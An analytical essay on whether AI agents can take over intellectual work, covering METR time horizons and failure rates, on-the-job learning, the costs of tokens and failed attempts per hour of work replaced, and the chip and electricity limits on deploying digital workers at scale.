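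The data favour a falling rate. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate because, when Gus Hamilton fitted the second formula to METR's results, k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but their k had hardly changed.

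This doesn't settle which curve is right. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and both give similar answers for tasks near the 50 per cent horizon. At 99 per cent success, Hamilton's curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the 99 per cent horizons as "deeply uncertain". Cotra reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the newest models in the analysis. Applying k = 0.6 to a model with a 40-hour horizon therefore assumes that k hasn't changed since.

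A low k could mean that agents get steadier as they work, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half 160 hours. The agent would then succeed at 58 per cent of 20-hour tasks and 45 per cent of 40-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant rate, 58 per cent at 20 hours would imply only 34 per cent at 40. The failure rate would appear to fall even though the agent never became more reliable during a task. Some tasks are consistently easy for a given model and others consistently hard, so this mixing probably explains at least part of the decline.

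A longer time horizon may also save less human work than it seems to. METR warns that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time.

### Memory and learning on the job

People's lower k might mean that they learn as they go. By the third week of a project, an analyst knows which data source is unreliable and which explanations have already failed. An AI agent can keep notes and reread them, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the work doesn't normally change the model itself. Anson Ho gave Claude about forty comments on an article, which could improve that draft but wouldn't help with the next article unless someone supplied them again.

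In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made this central to his case against the view that, even if AI progress stopped, the systems of the time would transform the economy more than the internet had. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing his podcast, and he thought large companies had held back because it was hard to get normal humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* summarises the claim as being that learning on the job is necessary for replacing most white-collar workers and is unsolved. Mowshowitz was less sceptical than Patel about many of the details.

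The "necessary" part is easier to doubt, because much of what an employee learns could be written in a file, such as that a certain client distrusts online surveys. But someone has to notice that the fact matters and write it down, and an editor may not be able to say what makes one cut better than another. More memory may not be enough either. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which models ran a simple simulated vending business for a long time. Every model had some runs that went wrong and never recovered, and these failures had no clear relationship to how much text the model could take in.

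*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that developers have no need to train models in advance on every piece of software if models will soon learn on the job by themselves. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what people can across the board) is not close. Patel expected developers to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

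The difficulty is partly technical. Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten, the third researcher in the September discussion, says that a model trained to imitate examples or a stronger model begins to lose earlier abilities after hundreds of small updates from one firm's work. Reinforcement learning updates change the model very little, so they do less damage but also teach it little that is new. Some developers already run a slower version of the loop. O'Neill says the company Cursor tests its coding model internally every five hours and replaces the previous version only if the new one is better. 张 writes that all three researchers expect such cycles to get shorter and would consider the problem solved once developers can release a new version every hour.

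### Why Patel changed his mind

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his reply to his critics, he still holds that the lack of learning he described makes models less productive, and that they are worse than people at almost everything. But he now expects this to change sooner, because he thinks AI systems could do the research needed to remove the limitation.

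The new argument depends on AI research resembling the kind of mathematics that models do well. Patel points out that the value of mathematics comes largely from new concepts, which models have not been good at producing. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by testing it. He also thinks many advances come from persistence and from combining ideas in neighbouring fields. One of his examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him people could have invented it two years earlier.

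He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up the work. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of users among the researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The spending figure shows how much the researchers rely on AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

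One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that before a system can improve on a measure, someone has to define one it can't cheat, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel answers that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements found on one measure often help elsewhere, as the transformer did after researchers built it for translation. His team compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

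This answers Wu well for the first stage of training. It is less convincing for the stage when a model must learn what a good report looks like, because a model can get better at predicting text without anyone having settled that question. O'Neill raises a deeper difficulty. He separates research with a clear, measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can state beforehand. Before GPT, a leading approach was to train AI on games, and by his account a person's intuition led to predicting text instead. 张 reports that nobody yet knows whether AI can make such leaps.

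Lambert (2026) accepts much of the same evidence in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, written a month before Patel's essay. He expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments far easier to run, but he doesn't expect this to change the nature of the models dramatically. If he is right, good ideas will become scarcer relative to the ability to carry them out, and learning on the job could remain unsolved for some time.

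People disagree about whether an AI system could learn enough without interacting with the outside world. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Others think a system gets good at solving problems only by working on real ones, which takes time however fast the system thinks.

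The forecasts still differ widely. In a debate hosted by Patel in late November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The difference between Patel's date and Erdil's is about a decade of work for the analyst.

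### What more thinking time can repair

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, checks its own work or tries again, all of which use more computing power. Ord argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that most recent gains in reasoning came from using much more computing power each time a model runs. The extra computing helps most when the model already has the information it needs and can recognise a good answer. GPT-6 Astra could probably have caught its mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment by thinking for longer, since it could examine both the token limit and the empty answers.

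Checks along the way can make a large difference to long tasks. Suppose a 40-hour task divides into eight parts of five hours each, a program can check every part, and the agent may redo a failed part once. With a 40-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, each attempt at a part fails 8.3 per cent of the time. The chance of completing the whole task is then

(1 − 0.083²)⁸ ≈ 0.95

compared with 0.5 for one unchecked attempt. If k is 0.6 and each part behaves like a separate five-hour task, the figure is about 77 per cent. Both calculations assume that a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first, which is too optimistic if the model fails because it doesn't know how to do that part at all.

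Without a reliable check, extra attempts mainly produce more drafts to choose from. A model that misunderstands what Ho wants in an article will judge its revisions by the same misunderstanding. It also can't deduce that a client distrusts online surveys if nobody has mentioned it, though a model with good judgement might think to ask. And in a long-running job like the simulated vending business, more time can give the agent more opportunities to go off course.

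A firm can often find out why a system failed a task by changing one thing at a time. It can first give the system more time, with the same instructions and files. If the result is no better, the firm can go back to the original time limit and add what an experienced colleague would know, such as previous reports and the client's comments on them. If that doesn't help either, the system may lack a necessary skill, and a person will have to do that part of the work until a better model arrives.

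## What does AI cost for each hour of human work it replaces?

Giving a system more time or another attempt costs money. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model released in November 2026, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose the market research analyst hands the analysis of the survey responses to this model, which reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000. The reading costs $16 and the writing $8, for a total of $24. The analyst would have needed eight hours at $37 an hour, so in this example AI costs $3 per hour of human work it replaces, a cost ratio of about 8 per cent.

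People who have studied METR's data disagree about whether real costs are this low and whether they rise as models take on longer tasks. Part of the disagreement is about what to count.

### What makes up the bill

The tokens a model writes include its reasoning, and the tokens it reads include instructions, files, web pages and the output of any programs it runs. An agent reads most of these many times, because the model keeps nothing between steps and has to reread the whole record of the task at each one.

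Suppose the survey analysis takes 16 steps. The agent starts with 12,500 tokens of instructions and data. Each step adds 15,000 tokens to the record, of which 12,500 are the model's own writing and 2,500 are new results. With n steps, a starting text of C tokens and d tokens added per step, the model reads

nC + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. Here that is 200,000 + 1,800,000, or 2 million, of which only 237,500 are new to the model. The repetition grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the task took 32 steps, the model would write twice as much but read almost four times as much, and the cost would rise from $24 to about $79.

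Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges much less for reading it again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for this, a fortieth of the normal price. Storing the text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, according to CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking AI spending. With caching, the 16-step run costs about $10.70 instead of $24, and the 32-step run about $22. Writing accounts for three quarters of the bill with caching, so a firm trying to reduce it further should look first at how much the model reasons. CloudZero finds the same share in an example with 40 steps.

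The price also depends on how soon the work is needed. Anthropic charges half its standard price for work that can wait up to a day, and double for output that arrives up to two and a half times faster. The same tokens can therefore cost four times as much if the analyst needs them before a meeting.

Failed attempts add to the bill. If each attempt costs C dollars and succeeds with probability p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs

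C / p

dollars. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure what agents can do, traces this "cost-of-pass" to work by Erol and colleagues. At a success rate of one half, the $24 run costs $48 per usable result. But suppose the model always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the other half, and the firm gives up after three attempts. It then spends $24 on each task that works and $72 on each one that doesn't, or $96 per usable result.

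A firm can also save time by running several attempts at once. Four parallel runs cost $96 and, if failures are independent, give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. Running up to four attempts one after another gives the same chance for $45 on average, because the firm stops at the first success.

Extra attempts can get expensive quickly. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system that solved almost none of its problems in one attempt, over 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 per cent with a million. Roughly doubling the success rate therefore took about a thousand times as many attempts. This was a favourable case because a program could test the answers. Brown and colleagues found that when no program can do this, the usual methods of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred attempts.

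None of these figures includes the cost of checking the AI's work, and some leave out other expenses. An agent that tunes a piece of software may have to run it hundreds of times, and METR recommends counting the cost of those runs along with the cost of the tokens.

### Why tokens get cheaper while tasks get dearer

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners at $25 per million tokens read. The models that followed it cost $10 from June and $8 from November, according to CloudZero. The price fell 68 per cent in seven months, mostly in a single step in June. If that overall pace continued, the price would drop about sevenfold in a year. Between June and November it fell by only 20 per cent, though Anthropic also made cached text much cheaper to reread.

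These prices are for models that were improving, so the price of what Mythos Preview could do in April has probably fallen further. Epoch AI explains that better training lets smaller models match earlier, larger ones. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a stronger one.

The research firm Artificial Analysis, whose figures CloudZero reproduces, measures AI models' ability and cost on an index of nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 at its highest effort setting and costs $10.04 per task. Fable 5.2 scores 62 at its default setting and costs $9.08 per task, slightly less than Opus, although its price per token is twice as high.

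At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, more than any of the other 72 models with a measured cost. Its predecessor Fable 5.1 cost $12.99. Since the price per token had fallen by a fifth, the new model must have used about two and a half times as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of reading and writing. Most of the expense comes from the last few points:

| Fable 5.2's effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
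|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | $3.10 | |
| Medium | 56 | $3.80 | $0.35 |
| High (default) | 62 | $9.08 | $0.88 |
| Extra high | 62 | $14.83 | No gain |
| Maximum | 65 | $26.54 | $5.82 compared with high |

A user content with last year's results can therefore pay less every few months, while one who always wants the best available result may pay more even after a price cut. Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR quotes, likewise found that a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper over time but that reaching the frontier keeps requiring more money. The dispute about hourly costs began with time horizons, which measure ability at the frontier.

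### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked what it costs to sustain METR's trend of AI models completing longer tasks. If models could do tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also tripled, AI would stay equally competitive with people. If the cost grew faster, the task lengths METR reports would increasingly describe work that is too expensive to hand over to AI.

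His measure is the cost of a task at the model's 50 per cent horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. He took the costs from a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. For each model, the chart has a curve of the horizon reached against the money allowed per task, with both axes on logarithmic scales. If T(C) is the horizon at a cost of C dollars, the hourly cost is

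C / T(C)

and all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

Ord calls the point where the hourly cost is lowest the sweet spot. There, spending 1 per cent more lengthens the horizon by 1 per cent. The same percentage increase has a larger effect below the sweet spot and a smaller one above it. He puts the saturation point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that a 1 per cent longer horizon requires 10 per cent more money. Ord says the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

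A human software engineer on this chart cost at least $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more closer to their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its final plateau began, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, almost three times as much as the engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its total cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

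Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend depended partly on spending that couldn't keep growing. If so, real use of agents would fall further behind the trend over time.

He acknowledged several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart had few models, all now old. METR seemed to have estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. Some models didn't submit their answers until the budget had nearly run out, which made their curves long and flat, then steep. He also compared costs with horizons rather than release dates, although his question was about change over time.

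Epoch AI objects that every model in the comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. On this view, high costs would delay the use of AI for a time that depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose a new ability first costs ten times what employers will pay. If its price falls sevenfold a year, they wait about 14 months. If it falls only as fast as the price of Anthropic's top public model did between June and November, they wait more than four years.

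### Budgets and actual spending

In 2026 one of Ord's critics used METR's records of individual runs to compare the costs of AI and human work. For each model, the critic selected tasks that the model had completed and that were close in length to its 50 per cent horizon, then divided the estimated cost of each run by the human cost of the same task. The ratio was about 3 per cent for the best models of the time, and it hadn't risen from one generation to the next. If human work costs $120 an hour, this ratio puts the AI cost at about $3.60 for each hour of work replaced.

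The results differ so much mainly because the horizontal axis of METR's chart shows the spending limit per task, not the amount spent on a typical task. METR ran each model with a large token budget, then calculated the horizon for each smaller budget by counting runs that hadn't finished within that budget as failures. Ord therefore divides the spending limit by the length of a task at the 50 per cent horizon.

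Ord's method can overstate the hourly cost. Suppose a model spends $2 per human hour on every task it completes, and some of those tasks would take a person eight hours. A budget of $8 would stop these runs halfway, while a budget of $16 would let them finish. Because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, the extra successes would raise the 50 per cent horizon to, say, two hours. Ord's method would then divide $16 by two hours to get $8 an hour, although no task cost more than $2 an hour.

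Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5. It completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when the budget exceeded $10. Beyond $10, most of the growth in the horizon came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. The critic applied a version of Ord's method to several models and got costs of $5 to $59 an hour, which were 9 to 64 times the median for tasks near each model's horizon. Because the error varies this much between models, it could produce a false trend or hide a real one.

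The critic is right on this point, because a firm that budgets $16 for an agent and gets the work done for $2 pays only $2. Ord's figure is closer to the amount a firm must be ready to spend on its most expensive task to get the full horizon.

The chart also probably underestimates what small budgets can buy. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that METR simply cut the agents off early. An agent that knew it had only $2 might have worked differently and finished something. Ord accepted this point in the discussion below the post.

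Greenblatt also separates two reasons why a bill can rise. If the analyst's $24 run becomes a $240 run because the model does 80 hours of human work instead of eight, the cost ratio stays at 8 per cent. If the run costs $240 for the same eight hours of work, the ratio rises to 81 per cent, and AI comes closer to costing as much as a person. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from longer tasks at a similar ratio, but illustrated this with invented curves, so it was a conjecture until someone looked at the data.

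Ord replied, correctly, that the sweet spot and the saturation point can become more expensive per hour even when a new model beats the old one at every budget. But users can keep their old budget and still get a better result, so a higher hourly cost at saturation is a problem only for those who need the model to do the longest tasks it can.

### Progress under a spending cap

The critic also asked how fast horizons would grow if firms refused to pay more than a fixed share of the human cost. The affordable 50 per cent horizon is the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within that limit. For a task of length T, the chance is

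P(completes the task) × P(stays within the cap, if it completes the task)

If a model completes 60 per cent of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of those successes cost no more than the cap, it completes 48 per cent of two-hour tasks within the cap. That is just under half, so its affordable horizon is a little under two hours. The critic fitted separate curves to the completion rate and to the share of successes within the cap, because the first fell as tasks got longer while the second rose.

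For models from 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The tightest cap would allow $3.75 per hour of an engineer's work at Ord's rate. The caps made little difference to the trend, since the fastest doubling time means sixteenfold growth in a year and the slowest means about twelvefold. A cap that halved the horizon would set users back by about three months.

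This is much better evidence about the trend than Ord's chart, but the tightest caps exclude some models, which leaves fewer points to fit a line through. METR also ran different models with different software and aimed to complete tasks rather than minimize cost, so some runs could have cost less.

The price estimates are also rough. For most runs, the data gave only the total number of tokens, so the critic multiplied that total by the average of the prices for reading and writing. For the analyst's run, this method gives $52.80 (2.2 million tokens at $24 per million), but the true price is $24, or about $10.70 with caching. The method overstates the price of agents that mostly reread their own records, so the actual ratio could well be below 3 per cent. The critic tested the method on a few runs with known costs and found it reasonable, but it could still distort the trend if newer agents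 reread much more than older ones did.

A more serious worry is that the 3 per cent figure comes only from successful runs. Models probably complete the easier tasks of any given length, and easier tasks need fewer tokens. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer, which the critic attributes to this selection. Including failed runs changed the ratio little for most models, but raised it for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive.

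Failures matter more as the success rate drops. If a successful run costs s and a failed one costs f, both as a share of the human cost, a firm that keeps trying until it succeeds pays on average

s + f × (1 − p)/p

per success. Take s = 3 per cent and suppose that failures cost five times as much, because the agent keeps going until its budget runs out. At a success rate of one half, the total is 18 per cent of the human cost. At one in ten, it is 138 per cent. An agent can therefore be cheap at its 50 per cent horizon and more expensive than a person on tasks well beyond it. A firm can avoid most of this by stopping hopeless runs early, if it can recognise them.

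Other researchers have studied whether newer models mainly save money or do more. McFadyen and colleagues, whom METR quotes, compared how models of different generations respond to extra spending. They attribute the gains mainly to reliability and to tasks that earlier models couldn't do, and less to efficiency. Folkerts and colleagues found both kinds of improvement in tests of multi-step cyber attacks. These results fit the critic's account better than Ord's, since gaining the ability to do new tasks doesn't make a model more expensive to use on tasks that earlier models could already do.

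METR has since described a measure, the expenditure horizon, that avoids dividing budgets by horizons. It is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same amount to spend. METR's researchers believe that for most tasks today, agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, so the two perform equally well at some budget in between. The measure stops working once an agent is better at every budget.

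### What current models and company bills add

The critic's data predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer evidence on cost is less direct. The best of it comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects on which the best agent satisfied 2.5 per cent of briefs in 2025. Anthropic reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1, which came out about two months earlier. If attempts are independent, an accepted project now takes 2.4 attempts on average instead of 5.6. Greater reliability can therefore make AI work cheaper even when each attempt costs more. If the cost per attempt had doubled between the two models, the cost per accepted project would still have fallen by about 13 per cent.

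How much AI saves also depends on who would otherwise do the work. The median project in the index paid about $17 an hour, and an engineer at Ord's rate earns seven times as much. The table below applies the cost of the analyst's run, $3 per hour of human work, to all three kinds of worker. It uses Fable 5.2's success rate on the freelance projects. The $3 is only an illustration, since a project with video or 3D design could use many more tokens.

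| Person whose work AI does | Pay per hour | Cost ratio of one attempt | Cost ratio per success | Per success, if token prices doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $120 | 2.5% | 6% | 12% |
| Market research analyst | $37 | 8% | 20% | 39% |
| Freelancer | $17 | 17% | 42% | 84% |

METR's tasks are mostly technical, and people who can do them are well paid. If AI costs 3 per cent as much as human labour on those tasks, the percentage could be much higher in ordinary office work, where pay is lower, even if the AI run cost the same.

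This may be why people use the newest models selectively. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". On their benchmark of difficult professional work, OpenAI's models gave the best results at almost every price, and a DeepSeek model was ahead only at the lowest prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and uses it only for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic itself recommends Opus at medium effort as the default.

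Companies' total bills are nevertheless rising. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) sums up the situation as "Token costs down, AI bills up". Bills are rising partly because usage-based pricing has replaced fixed licences, as *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) explains, so every extra run now adds to the bill. *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) describes two consulting firms' reports in which the main concern has moved from whether AI works to whether companies can sustain the spending.

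Kelly (2026), in *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'*, reports a survey by Cloudera, a software vendor, in which 89 per cent of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. "Redesigned" could mean no more than a switch to a cheaper model. CloudZero, which sells a remedy for AI overspending, surveyed 260 senior finance leaders and found that 32 per cent of companies exceeded their AI budgets by more than a fifth. Still, the surveys are consistent with what individual companies have done.

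*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites a June estimate that the heaviest corporate users of AI spent around $7,500 per employee a month. Uber limited its staff to $1,500 a month each. In October, Apple cut the daily AI allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 (Blake, 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*).

An allowance of $200 a day is hard to reconcile with a cost ratio of 3 per cent. At $3.60 an hour, the allowance would buy about 56 hours of engineering work every day, and few employers would want to ration that. Perhaps engineers spend much of it on failed runs, abandoned drafts and expensive settings, so an hour of useful work costs far more than $3.60. They may also use AI for things that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as trying five designs before choosing one. That spending can be worthwhile, but it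 doesn't replace 56 hours of human work. To tell these explanations apart, a company would need to record which results people used and how long the same work would have taken them, as well as what it spent.

Some firms have saved money without giving up the work. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of its advanced AI tasks by up to 56 per cent by sending requests to cheaper models where it could. Such savings would matter more if token prices rose. Landymore argues that prices might rise because AI companies are in effect subsidising their customers to win business, and that a shortage of computing power could also raise them. At the illustrative rates in the table, AI would still be far cheaper than the engineer if token prices doubled, but the freelancer's client would save only 16 per cent and would still have to check the work.

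## Could there be enough computing power for AI to do most intellectual work?

One firm can hand its analyst's survey to AI for $3 per hour of human work without affecting the price. But if every firm handed over everything its staff do at a computer, they would all bid for the same chips, and the price would rise until some of them gave up.

Suppose the world's chips can run enough AI to do 100 hours of human work a day, at a cost of $3 per hour of work. Each day, firms now pay people for 40 hours of software engineering at $120 an hour, 80 hours of market analysis at $37 and 200 hours of freelance work at $17. If AI were priced at $3 an hour, firms would want it to do all 320 hours. Above $17, AI would cost more than the freelancers, so firms would want it for only the other 120 hours, which is still more than the chips can supply. The price therefore rises to $37, where replacing an analyst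 no longer saves money. AI does all the engineering and 60 hours of the analysis, and people do the rest. With enough chips for 300 hours, the price would be $17, and it would fall to $3 only once the chips could supply all 320.

### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's stock of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest, could produce. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of them, making up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model somewhat behind the best ones. Epoch AI calculated how long a rack of 72 chips takes to read a request and write the answer, then corrected the result using 111 test runs.

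The number of tokens the chips can generate per second depends heavily on the length of the input. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips can generate 20 billion tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is about average for coding agents, they generate 6 billion. With 128,000, they generate only 500 million. Longer inputs reduce output because the chips must process the whole input first and then retrieve their stored record of it for every new token.

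This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, but demand grows about tenfold by the available measures. Even if demand started at a fifth of supply, it would catch up with supply in 18 months. Software engineers alone, of whom there are about 30 million, could use a lot of this capacity. A 2025 survey found that 47 per cent of developers used AI daily. If that share of all engineers used as much as Meta's employees do on average, they would use about 200 million tokens per second. If they used as much as Apple allowed some of its engineers, they would use about 4 billion.

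These measures are weak evidence of a shortage, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Token counts don't distinguish large models' output from small models', and usage grew while prices were changing. Epoch AI predicted in May that tokens from large models would become more expensive. Anthropic had already cut some users' quotas at peak hours, as a company short of chips might do instead of raising prices. Yet the price of Anthropic's top models fell by two thirds between April and November. More efficient models may have offset the shortage, or the shortage may be milder than the token counts suggest.

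### How many workers' output could the chips supply?

The number of full-time workers whose output the chips could match is

S × f × u × 3,600 × 168 / (40 × h)

where S is the number of tokens per second that all the chips could write, f the share of computing power used for inference, u the share of the time the chips are busy, and h the number of tokens AI writes to replace an hour of human work. Chips can run for all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time worker supplies 40.

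One can estimate S for the end of 2026 by multiplying the Blackwell figure by 2.5, to include all other AI chips, and then by a year's growth. The factor of 2.5 probably overstates the older chips' contribution a little. For growth, Epoch AI's trend for inference capacity gives 3.4, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of the world's stock in 2025 at threefold. The best models also need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token, and Epoch AI guesses that half of that price was profit margin, so S has to be divided by about 3.75.

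The share of computing power used for inference is uncertain because companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the rest for research, including training. In GATE, a forecasting model, the split between training and inference is a choice that changes over time. The cases below use shares of 40 and 80 per cent for inference. The higher share is based on the assumption that other owners of chips mostly run models rather than train them.

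Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives two ways to estimate how many tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. The first is based on the speed of human thought, which is around 380 words a minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. A model might need that many if each token achieved as much as the same amount of human thought. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour.

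| Step | Low case | High case | Workers if only this step moves from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second from Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | 0.5 billion (long inputs) | 6 billion (medium inputs) | 36 million |
| Growth in computing power during 2026 | 3-fold | 3.4-fold | 3.4 million |
| Share used for inference | 40% | 80% | 6 million |
| Tokens written per hour of human work | 1 million | 30,000 | 101 million |
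| **Full-time workers** | **3 million** | **2.7 billion** | |

Both cases assume that the chips are busy half the time, since providers need spare capacity for peaks in demand. In the low case, S is 1 billion tokens per second. Inference at half capacity uses 200 million of those, or 121 trillion tokens a week. Each worker's 40-hour week takes 40 million tokens.

The high case is about 900 times the low one. Tokens per hour of work account for a factor of 33 and the length of the input for a factor of 12, while the number of chips explains little of the gap. The low case probably overstates the computing power that long inputs need, because Epoch AI treats every request as new and leaves out the savings from caching. The high case is even more doubtful, because a model may not be able to do an hour's work with as few tokens as a person's thoughts would fill. It also assumes that every attempt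 succeeds, and the number of workers would halve if half the attempts failed.

The middle of the range (the geometric mean of the low and high cases) is about 90 million workers. caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that the world has roughly 1 billion knowledge workers, so 90 million would be about 9 per cent of them.

Published estimates vary just as much with the method. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It started from 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the number of tokens in a person's daily thoughts gives 80 million workers, while dividing it by the number GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. An older method divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain and gives only about 100,000.

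*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a worldwide figure of 6.8 million AI workers for early 2026. One of its methods estimates how many AI workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year could pay for. This measures what customers were buying, which can be far less than the chips could produce.

caseymilkweed avoids counting tokens and estimates that half an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip replaces an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. The chips installed at the end of 2024 could then supply at most 8 million hours of work every hour. The stock has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts it at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If it has tripled again during 2026, and half of it runs inference half the time, the same method gives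 about 95 million full-time workers. The agreement with the middle estimate is partly luck, but it does suggest that neither extreme is the best guess.

### Chips and electricity

At 3.4-fold growth a year, 90 million workers would become 1 billion in about two years, and even the low case would reach 1 billion in under five. Whether computing power can keep growing that fast depends on factories and power grids.

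The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

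Companies want to build more data centres than power grids can supply. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the market now uses at its peak, according to Eastmoney's Chinese-language summary, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak. Money seems less scarce than electricity, since the International Energy Agency expects investors to spend about $4 trillion on data centres by 2030.

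Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concludes that the bottleneck is power grids, not AI chips. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists bottlenecks in both, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, as well as computer memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip. So a firm that gets its grid connection early may still have to wait for chips.

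These limits matter a great deal if AI-focused data centres triple their power use by 2030, as the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt rose by about a third a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the whole industry keeps up that pace, tripling the electricity would give about 13 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2025, whereas growth of 3.4-fold a year would give more than 450 times as much.

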